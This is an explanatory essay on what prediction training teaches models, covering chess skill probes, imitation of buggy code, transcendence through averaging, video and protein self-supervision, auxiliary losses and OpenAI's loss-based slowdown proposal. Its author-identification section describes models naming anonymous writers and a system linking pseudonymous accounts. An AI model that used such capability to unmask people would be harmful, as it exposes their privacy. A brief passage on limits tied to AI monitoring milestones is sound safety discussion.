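Twenty random moves look like the work of two terrible players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The unchanged model seems to have continued them at that low level, even though it could play much better. Raising its skill estimate recovered about half of the drop from its usual win rate, and the unfamiliar positions may explain some of the rest. The results from lowering the estimate are weaker evidence, because many ways of disturbing a network make it play worse.

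From the standard position, raising the estimate hardly helped. Karvonen suggests this is because the players in the training games had an average rating of 1,690, which was already beyond the model's ability. The experiment therefore shows that a model can play better than it does by default, but not that it can play better than the people it learned from.

### Finding the best move inside a model that blunders

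Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, which predicts human moves from a board position and the players' rating category. Because the model is given the rating, it doesn't have to infer skill, and they could change the rating while keeping the position and the network the same. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but switches to the best move at some higher rating.

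Linear probes then tested whether the network's internal states represent 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly varied with the rating. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect, and each concept is a fact about the current board, so the information could remain in the network without influencing the move.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. On new positions in the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating, the share in the lowest band was still 80.0%. So the network's internal state contained most of what it needed to find the best move, even when it predicted a blunder.

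However, Jiao and colleagues retrained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. They also used only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest rating. In another test, they strengthened the internal features related to a concept without retraining anything, which raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with only 16.3% when they strengthened random features. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

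### How bugs in a prompt affect the code that follows

Programmers differ in skill too, and someone who has made one mistake in a file is more likely to make another. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one, Codex wrote worse code than it did after a high-quality prompt, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

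OpenAI's researchers thought that the bugs confusing the model was unlikely to be a large factor, because they had chosen a kind of mistake that is common on GitHub. The gap's growth with model size also supports them, since larger models usually cope better with confusing input but should be better at noticing signs of a careless programmer. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't look inside Codex for an estimate of the programmer's skill, as Karvonen did for chess players.

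Later studies found similar failures but are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that a single potential bug more than halved the rate at which one model's programs passed their tests. But the model had to finish the program that contained the bug, so even an excellent programmer would have had to notice the bug and work around it.

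*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4, on code in which programmers had often made mistakes. On average, the models produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4 was right 12% of the time, compared with 30% on ordinary code. About 44% of the models' bugs were identical to past human bugs. A model may reproduce a bug because it memorized the faulty version, or because the code is easy for anyone to get wrong. Either would lower its loss on human code without requiring an estimate of the programmer's skill. The tested models are also well behind current ones, and developers can use later training to remove much of this default imitation.

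### Identifying authors from their writing

Knowing who wrote a text helps a predictor even more than knowing how skilled the writer is, and current models can often identify the writer from the text. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, none of which had been public. For comments by active Reddit users, it gave the right username 69% of the time.

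Accuracy was higher for people whose writing the model had probably seen more of in pre-training, as we would expect if it had learned their habits by predicting their texts. But accuracy also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering, so some of its success may come from deliberate inference, such as considering who would know this much about a narrow subject. A base model might never do this while predicting a token.

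Models don't always show this ability when asked about it. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. Claude responded that it didn't know who he was, yet it reliably identified him from his writing. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 unpublished words about a Ukrainian television series, though the topic left fewer likely authors. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different writer.

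*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that links people's pseudonymous accounts. It found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of the links it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Because the system searches for candidates and then compares them, its success is stronger evidence of what people can build with language models than of what the models learn from prediction alone.

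### Averaging out errors

A model can outperform the people in its training data by averaging out their errors, by combining what different people know, or by using abilities it acquired only because prediction requires them.

Averaging can work even in the weak player's game. Suppose the predictor gives the best move 42.5% and three other moves 25%, 20% and 12.5%. When a model generates moves or text, a setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random its choices are. It changes each probability *p*ᵢ to

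*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ).

At temperature τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the model plays the best move 42.5% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so about 60% of the time. Near τ = 0 it always plays the move it rates most probable, which here is the best move. A perfect predictor of a weak player can therefore play far better than that player, as long as the player's mistakes are spread over several moves. If half of all weak players make the same mistake in a position, the model makes it every time near τ = 0. Lowering the temperature makes play worse in that position, but raising the model's estimate of the player's skill could help.

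In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Lichess games. They trained three 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, without giving the models anyone's rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1500, well above everyone in their training data. The third didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

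They also proved that a model can't achieve this at τ = 1 if it predicts perfectly and every player is equally likely to have produced each example. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. In games against Stockfish, lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model seems to have gained mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

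Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes that remain at 1500 are more often shared between players. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the games by stronger players. The model's size may also have limited it. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters and trained on games by stronger players, but it played below their average level. Training larger models on the same three sets of games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

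### Combining what different people know

A lawyer and a cryptographer can each answer 90% of the questions in their own field and 10% of those in the other's. On an exam split evenly between the two subjects, each scores 50%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that predicts them perfectly also scores 50% at τ = 1. But suppose each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. The model's score is then

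0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model beats both experts without lowering the temperature, because a question's subject is evidence about who would answer it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since they assume that each expert is equally likely to answer every question.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from averaging by inventing a world of fictional people and places and simulating experts who write about it. In their averaging experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A version of GPT-2 trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly near τ = 0, but did about as well as a single expert at τ = 1.

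The researchers then gave each expert an area of expertise. Even when every expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model could reach almost perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy improved as the experts stuck more closely to their own subjects. Some of this gain may still come from averaging, because the experts' mistakes were random and the researchers scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

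Answering a question that no single expert could answer was much harder. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that place, but neither could say who governs the person's birthplace. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on the individual facts and on 80,000 combined facts that some expert knew in full. It got 34% of new combinations right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Rewording the individual facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

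Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that this splits a question no single expert can answer into two that can be answered separately. The model draws first on the expert on birthplaces, then on the expert on governors.

### Abilities that only the predictor needs

Averaging may seem to explain most cases of models outperforming their sources. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors, as their models did, is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. This seems right for their chess models, because the advantage depended on a low sampling temperature and consisted mostly of fewer blunders.

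Averaging can't explain the 34%, however, because the experts in that experiment never wrote anything false, so there were no errors to average out. The result is modest, but it comes from combining knowledge. Averaging also can't explain how Finzi and colleagues' transformer learned to estimate the missing rows of a table, since the program that wrote its data never estimated anything.

Author identification is probably the best example in ordinary text. The reviews in the conference study were about machine learning, and none of them demonstrated how to recognise a stranger's prose. A model can acquire some of this ability because knowing who wrote a text makes the next word easier to predict. It is unclear how much of Fable's accuracy comes from prediction and how much from later training in reasoning. Comparing Fable with its base model would help settle this.

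In the online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu imagine training a model on text written by a superintelligence. Because the model has to predict each token in a single pass through its network, it would need great ability before its output began to resemble the source's. When dxu asks whether the same holds for human text, habryka predicts that a model would become vastly superhuman at many things, such as memorising facts and predicting text, before it could write like a person.

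Those examples are sound, but they don't show that the model would also be better at law or chess. The argument is weakest where a model can predict people by reproducing the reasoning they write down, as Christiano suggested. None of the experiments with simulated experts tested whether a model can discover a skill that nobody in its training data has, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover this.

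habryka also doubts that prediction teaches a model to use its abilities over a long task. Someone working on a hard problem learns to restate the question now and then so as not to lose track of it. A predictor does this only where the people in its training text did, because training never lets it benefit from writing something useful for later. habryka expects that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit.

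## Self-supervision beyond text, and auxiliary losses

As with text, researchers can hide part of a photograph, a video or a protein and train a network to fill it in, using the hidden part as the correct answer. They can also add a prediction task to a system that is learning to do something else. They pick tasks that seem to require the competence they want. Some networks have learned that competence, while others have learned an easier way to score well.

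### Placing patches of a photograph

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They cut two neighbouring square patches out of a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions the second had occupied relative to the first. If the first patch shows a cat's eye and the second an ear, a network that recognises the cat can place the ear above the eye. They chose this task over predicting missing pixels because one kind of object can look different in a huge number of ways.

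The researchers foresaw that the network might follow a line or a texture from one patch into the next. To prevent this, they left a gap of about half a patch's width and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. The network still found another shortcut. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out a little smaller than the red and blue parts. The network could use the resulting colour fringes to locate each patch in the photograph, and so work out the patches' relative position without recognising anything.

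Doersch and his co-authors noticed the problem when the network treated some patches as similar only because they came from the same part of a photograph. To confirm it, they trained a network to predict a single patch's position in its photograph. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the contrast between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321. For the main task, they either removed this contrast or replaced two of the three colour channels with noise. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring the colours while keeping the brightness sharp.

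The network placed 38.4% of patches correctly, about as well as people do, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy barely rose, to 39.2%, when all the patches came from inside objects, so the task apparently depends on knowledge of whole scenes as much as knowledge of objects. Training on the patch task still helped the network learn to find objects. After further training on a standard detection test, it scored 46.3, compared with 39.8 for the same network without the patch task and 54.2 for one first trained on a million labelled images. At estimating the angles of surfaces in a room, it nearly matched a network first trained with labels. Doersch and colleagues suggest that labels do little to teach geometry, because the direction a chair faces doesn't matter once a network has identified it as a chair.

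### Predicting video without predicting pixels

A pixel predictor mostly has to predict random detail, as Finzi and colleagues found with small images. That detail is useless for understanding a scene. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, instead predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a video.

An encoder turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers, called representations. A predictor uses these to estimate the representations that a second encoder produces for the hidden part. Because the system learns its own representations, it can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. It could also give every video the same representation, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. To discourage this, the second encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the first's.

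Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested whether V-JEPA had learned how objects behave. They borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. At each moment *t*, the model's "surprise" is its prediction error,

*S*ₜ = ‖*p*(*f*(past frames)) − *g*(future frames)‖₁,

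where *f* and *g* are the two encoders, *p* is the predictor, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.7) and the actual representation is (0.1, 0.9), the surprise is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The researchers showed the model pairs of nearly identical videos. In one of each pair something impossible happened, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The model passed if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video.

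V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on a second test and 62% on a third, which uses real footage. Chance is 50%. For each physical property, the researchers used the number of past frames that gave the best score, but they did this for every model, and V-JEPA stayed above chance when they fixed the number. V-JEPA did well on whether hidden objects continue to exist, but showed no clear gain over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

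The training task didn't need to resemble the test closely. V-JEPA was trained to fill in regions hidden for a whole clip, and adding future prediction to the training made it slightly worse at the physics test. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points, though it lowers action-recognition scores by about 20. A model trained repeatedly on the same 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on every property. The choice of footage mattered more. Tutorial videos worked best. Training on short clips of hand movements left the model near chance, but that collection was also much smaller.

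VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network by the same measure. Two language models that accept video, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, also did little better than an untrained network when the researchers asked them which video in each pair was impossible. This comparison is less direct because the language models had to answer in words, while the researchers read V-JEPA's error straight from the network. Both language models are also now old, and Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as wrong.

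These results held up poorly on harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests models on scenes with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and moving cameras that take objects out of view. The table gives each model's best result over many settings.

| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Its own representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
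| V-JEPA 2 | Its own representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed images | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mainly text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

Part of the gap probably comes from limited memory. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, and the new test hides objects for longer than earlier tests did.

### Whether prediction error measures physical surprise

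A video can be hard to predict for reasons other than physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half of the videos the ball stopped at platform level, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the opening.

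The model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. It therefore seemed to have learned that objects need support but not that they are solid, since its error was higher for a ball stopping in mid-air and lower for one falling through the platform. This may also explain part of the earlier pattern, since V-JEPA scored 98% on support but had no clear advantage on solidity in one of the tests that Garrido and colleagues used.

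Hristov and colleagues also tried using a single error threshold to detect impossible events. It was right 54% of the time and flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every video of a ball landing normally on the platform. When they tested a smaller version of the model on another set of videos, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised the error, even though a person would find such a clip the easiest to predict.

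A network's prediction error, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of what it knows. Results differ when researchers train probes to tell possible events from impossible ones. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the most flexible probe scored 78% on IntPhys 2 with V-JEPA 2 and 76% with the original VideoMAE, a pixel predictor. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds that models built to generate video do about as well as V-JEPA 2 on the same test, though all of them score only between 55% and 68%. With linear probes, however, Hristov and colleagues got 58% for V-JEPA 2 and 49% for VideoMAE's successor. Predicting pixels may teach a network nearly as much physics as predicting representations does, but in a form that is harder to read out. A pixel predictor's error also includes its errors on every texture and shadow, which can easily outweigh the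 error from a missing ball.

The moving target doesn't seem to be essential either. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports similar physics scores for a variant in which the network that supplies the targets stays fixed.

### Learning a protein's shape from its sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* explains that the ESM models learn by filling in masked letters in these strings, without being trained on protein shapes.

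Models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences can still learn about the proteins' shapes, because evolution leaves evidence of them in the sequences. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids of a protein touch when it folds, and the protein holds together only if they have opposite electric charges. In half of the related proteins found in nature, the 20th is positive and the 75th negative, and in the other half the charges are reversed. A model that has to fill in the 75th charge has a loss of 1 bit if it ignores the 20th, and no loss if it has learned the connection. Training therefore rewards the model for learning which amino acids depend on each other, and these are often the ones that touch.

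To measure this, researchers train a probe to predict which pairs of amino acids touch. For a protein with *L* amino acids, they take the *L* most confident guesses, excluding near neighbours on the chain, and calculate the fraction that really touch. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, found that this fraction rises steadily with training compute, up to its largest model of 6 billion parameters.

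Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, inferred contacts from an earlier model, ESM-2, without the probe. They changed each amino acid in a protein to every other type and recorded how ESM-2's predictions changed elsewhere in the chain. The average precision for distant contacts was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a standard statistical model fitted to each protein's known relatives and 0.87 for a probe trained on real structures. ESM-2 had therefore learned a good deal about structure from masked prediction alone.

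They then concluded that ESM-2 hadn't learned the physics of folding. It did better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which shouldn't matter to a model that calculates forces. They also found evidence in shortened proteins. One variant of human myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the usual coils. ESMFold, which predicts structures using ESM-2, gave the remaining chain its normal shape, even though this exposes water-repelling parts that the missing coils would normally cover. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, made the same mistake.

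In a third experiment, the researchers masked a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, then revealed more letters until ESM-2 recognised the contact. Revealing letters next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing letters at random, and recognition often came suddenly. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 detected none of the contact with 13 extra letters on each side of the segments, and all of it with 14. ESM-2 seems to have stored pairs of short patterns that tend to touch, and to look them up. This works well on natural proteins because evolution reuses the same patterns, so masked prediction puts little pressure on a model to learn the physics.

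Nobody has published the same tests on Biohub's newer models, which are much better at practical tasks. Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which turns the language model's representations into three-dimensional structures, in May 2026. According to Biohub, it matches or beats AlphaFold3 at predicting how proteins fit together. Researchers used it to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of these designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, compared with 15% to 29% of designs based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to known sequences, which Biohub takes as a sign that the model isn't just retrieving old answers.

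That rules out copying whole proteins, but a new combination of familiar patterns would also look unlike anything in a database. Proteins with unfamiliar patterns would be a better test. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, the computational biologist Martin Steinegger calls performance on such proteins his biggest question, because his team found that the first ESMFold wasn't especially good at them.

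### Extra objectives for an agent in a maze

Researchers can also run self-supervision alongside another objective. This is most attractive in reinforcement learning, where an agent may wander for thousands of steps before it earns any reward and so has almost nothing to learn from. In 2016, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent called UNREAL in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It explored three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, collecting apples and looking for exits. One network served several objectives at once:

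*L* = *L*(main) + λ₁ *L*(value replay) + λ₂ *L*(pixel control) + λ₃ *L*(reward prediction)

Each λ is a number that sets how much an extra objective counts.

- The main loss trains the agent to choose actions that earn reward and to estimate how much reward lies ahead.
- Value replay gives it more practice at that estimate, using stored experience.
- Pixel control divides the screen into small squares and trains the network to work out which actions would change each square the most.
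- Reward prediction shows the network three recent frames and asks whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.

Pixel control trains the network to change a given part of the screen, which it can't learn to do without learning how turning and walking affect the view. The agent needs this knowledge to reach an apple, and it can learn it before it has found one. Changing the screen was not the intended task, and the pixel-control part never chose the agent's actions.

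Reward prediction had an obvious shortcut. If only one step in a hundred brings a reward, a network that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time. The researchers therefore chose training examples so that half of them led to a reward.

UNREAL learned the mazes about ten times as fast as the same agent without the extra objectives, and averaged 87% of expert human players' scores. On a set of Atari games, it averaged 880% of expert human scores. That average is a poor guide to performance on a typical game, because a few games in which machines score extremely high can dominate it.

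### Predicting several tokens at once

Unlike the maze agent, language models get feedback at every token, but much of it concerns easy, local predictions. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict the next *n* tokens from each position. These predictions share most of the network, and each has a small separate part. After training, developers can discard the parts that predict tokens beyond the next one and use the model normally.

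Let *X* be the next token and *Y* the one after it. In ordinary training, the model predicts *Y* only after seeing *X*, so the lowest possible loss on the two is *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*). If it has to predict both from the same position, the lowest possible loss is

*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) + 2 *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *H*(*Y* | *X*).

*I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information, the number of bits each token provides about the other. It counts twice here but only once in ordinary training, as part of *H*(*X*).

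Suppose a sentence continues with either "brother himself" or "sister herself", and each is equally likely unless the reader remembers an earlier chapter. In ordinary training, remembering the chapter reduces a model's loss by 1 bit, all of it on the first word, because the second word follows from the first. In two-token prediction, the model predicts both words before seeing either, so remembering reduces the loss at that position by 2 bits. The extra objective therefore gives more weight to words that determine what comes later.

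A 13-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. DeepSeek later used a version of it to train DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, to predict one additional token at each position. In smaller trial runs, this had improved scores on most of DeepSeek's tests. Predicting the extra token also speeds up text generation, because the model can draft two tokens at a time and check the second, which is right 85 to 90% of the time.

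### Reasoning before each guess

Yudkowsky observed that a model has only a moment to predict a word that the writer may have spent an hour choosing. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed that limit with a method they call reinforcement pre-training, in which the model writes out a chain of reasoning before guessing the next token. It writes eight chains for each token, and each chain gets a reward of 1 if its guess is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. As in ordinary prediction, the text supplies the correct answers.

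They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict, since reasoning about the rest would be wasteful. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Model and method | Easiest tokens tested | Hardest tokens tested |
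|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary prediction | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training | 45.1% | 23.8% |

The model was very bad at using its reasoning for this purpose at first, but it learned to do it. The gain over ordinary prediction is only three or four points, and the comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit because the original model had no extra training on this kind of text. Accuracy was still improving as the researchers added compute.

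The model's reasoning also improved on other tasks. Its score rose from 51.2 to 56.3 on a set of mathematics questions and from 68.9 to 71.1 on a broad academic test. When the researchers instead trained the original model on the same texts with ordinary next-token prediction, its mathematics score fell from 51.2 to 10.7, and later reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0. This is probably because published solutions are short and polished, so predicting them taught the model to drop the long, hesitant reasoning it relied on.

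Rewarding correct guesses differs from minimising log loss. If the next word is "is" 60% of the time and "was" 40% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always guessing "is", and nothing rewards it for estimating how likely "was" is. The method also takes far more compute. With eight chains of reasoning of 1,000 tokens each, the model generates 8,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. Dong and colleagues trained only on mathematics and started from a model that had already gone through ordinary pre-training, so their results don't show that the method could replace ordinary pre-training.

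### Whether a competent agent must contain a predictive model

Prediction tasks seem to help agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that, under certain conditions, an agent has to learn to predict. Anyone who watches such an agent choose between goals can calculate from its choices how its environment works.

The environment must have a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It must also be competent at every goal made up of at most *n* steps, meaning its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

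Suppose we want to know the probability *p* that pulling a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and give it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If *k* is 10, a competent agent bets on more than 10, and if *k* is 60, it bets on at most 60. If it switches when *k* is about 30, then *p* is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is at most

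√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *p* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, that is about 0.07, and with *n* = 1,001 it is about 0.02. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. The researchers also show that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of each action need not contain a model.

Here "contain" means only that the agent's choices determine the probabilities. The theorem does not show that the agent stores them separately or consults them when it plans. It also requires the agent to do well at every goal, including odd ones about counting doors. An agent with a narrow range of goals can manage with much less knowledge of its environment. For example, the Manhattan models found shortest routes but failed after detours.

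When an agent does have to be this versatile, its intended task requires a predictive model. A prediction loss then trains something the agent would have to learn anyway, and it provides a training signal at every step instead of only when a reward arrives.

### When an added objective helps and when it does harm

Let *g* be the gradient of the main loss, *h* the gradient of the added one and λ its weight. A small training step of size η changes the main loss by about

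−η(*g*·*g* + λ *g*·*h*).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, *g*·*h* is positive and the added objective speeds up learning of the main task. If *g* = (1, 0) and *h* = (−2, 3), then *g*·*h* = −2. With λ = 1, the step increases the main loss. With λ = 0.1, it still reduces the main loss, but by a fifth less than it would without the added objective. This is one reason developers usually give extra objectives small weights. But the formula covers only a single step. Before a maze agent finds its first apple, *g* is close to zero and gives no information about which features will be useful later.

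An added objective is most useful when its difficult part is also a difficult part of the main task. In a maze, this is true of pixel control but not of reconstructing the picture. When Jaderberg and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing what the agent saw, the agent learned faster at first but ended up with a lower score than it reached with no extra objective. The researchers thought this was because the network could reconstruct almost the whole picture while ignoring the one object that matters, the apple. An apple that covers 10 × 10 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame makes up only 1.4% of the picture.

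Competition for capacity explains some other failures. Gloeckle and colleagues found that multi-token prediction made small models worse at programming and helped only larger ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, predicting four tokens at once lowered scores on multiple-choice tests, while predicting two made little difference. The state a model computes at each position has a limited size, so information about the fourth token leaves less room for information about the first.

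An added objective can also introduce a shortcut that the main objective didn't have. Zhong and colleagues show this with a map that has only two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A small model learns one table for the next point and another for the step after that. Ordinary training teaches it that A leads to C. With two-step prediction, it also has to predict that A leads to E in two steps. Since C and D both lead to E, it can improve that prediction by strengthening either A → C or A → D. It strengthens both, although no route in the data goes from A to D.

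The same pressure also usefully pulls together the model's representations of places that lead to the same future. In transformers trained on random maps, the similarity between such representations rose from 0.05 with ordinary training to 0.23 with two-token prediction. To keep this benefit without the false connections, Zhong and colleagues added two losses. One pulls the model's forecast of its own later state towards the state it actually reaches, and the other pulls that forecast towards the token that belongs there. The resulting models produced legal routes more often, on both artificial maps and Manhattan taxi rides.

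The best weight for an added objective can also change during training. Reconstruction helped the maze agent early and hurt it late, so removing it partway might have kept the faster start without the lower final score. DeepSeek similarly lowered the weight of the additional-token loss in DeepSeek-V3 from 0.3 to 0.1 for the last third of training.

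## What a model's prediction loss says about its abilities

Companies rarely reveal how well their largest models predict text. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use prediction loss to agree on when to slow down. Such an agreement would work best if models with the same loss always had about the same abilities, but the evidence so far shows that they don't.

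### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

Pachocki argues that benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, can't track progress for long because new models soon get nearly everything on them right. Loss on unseen text doesn't have this problem, and in Pachocki's view it has reliably signalled new abilities. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the main figures, all measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase.

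| Model | Log loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

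*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these losses use natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and raising that probability to 47% would lower the loss only to 0.76. Multiplying these losses by 1.44 converts them to bits. GPT-4's loss is about 1.3 bits per token.

The change in mathematics was large. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a company chat thread. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

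He therefore proposes limits for all developers, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, and then the next limit would apply. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and suspects that nobody may be testing for them today.

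That last admission is a problem for anyone who has to choose the limits. The table matches abilities to losses after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models also had much more post-training than the earlier ones, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from better prediction.

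### How fast the loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the same figures for METR, which tests what AI models can do. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

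Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss also fell very unevenly, which the early line does not show. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a few months apart. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

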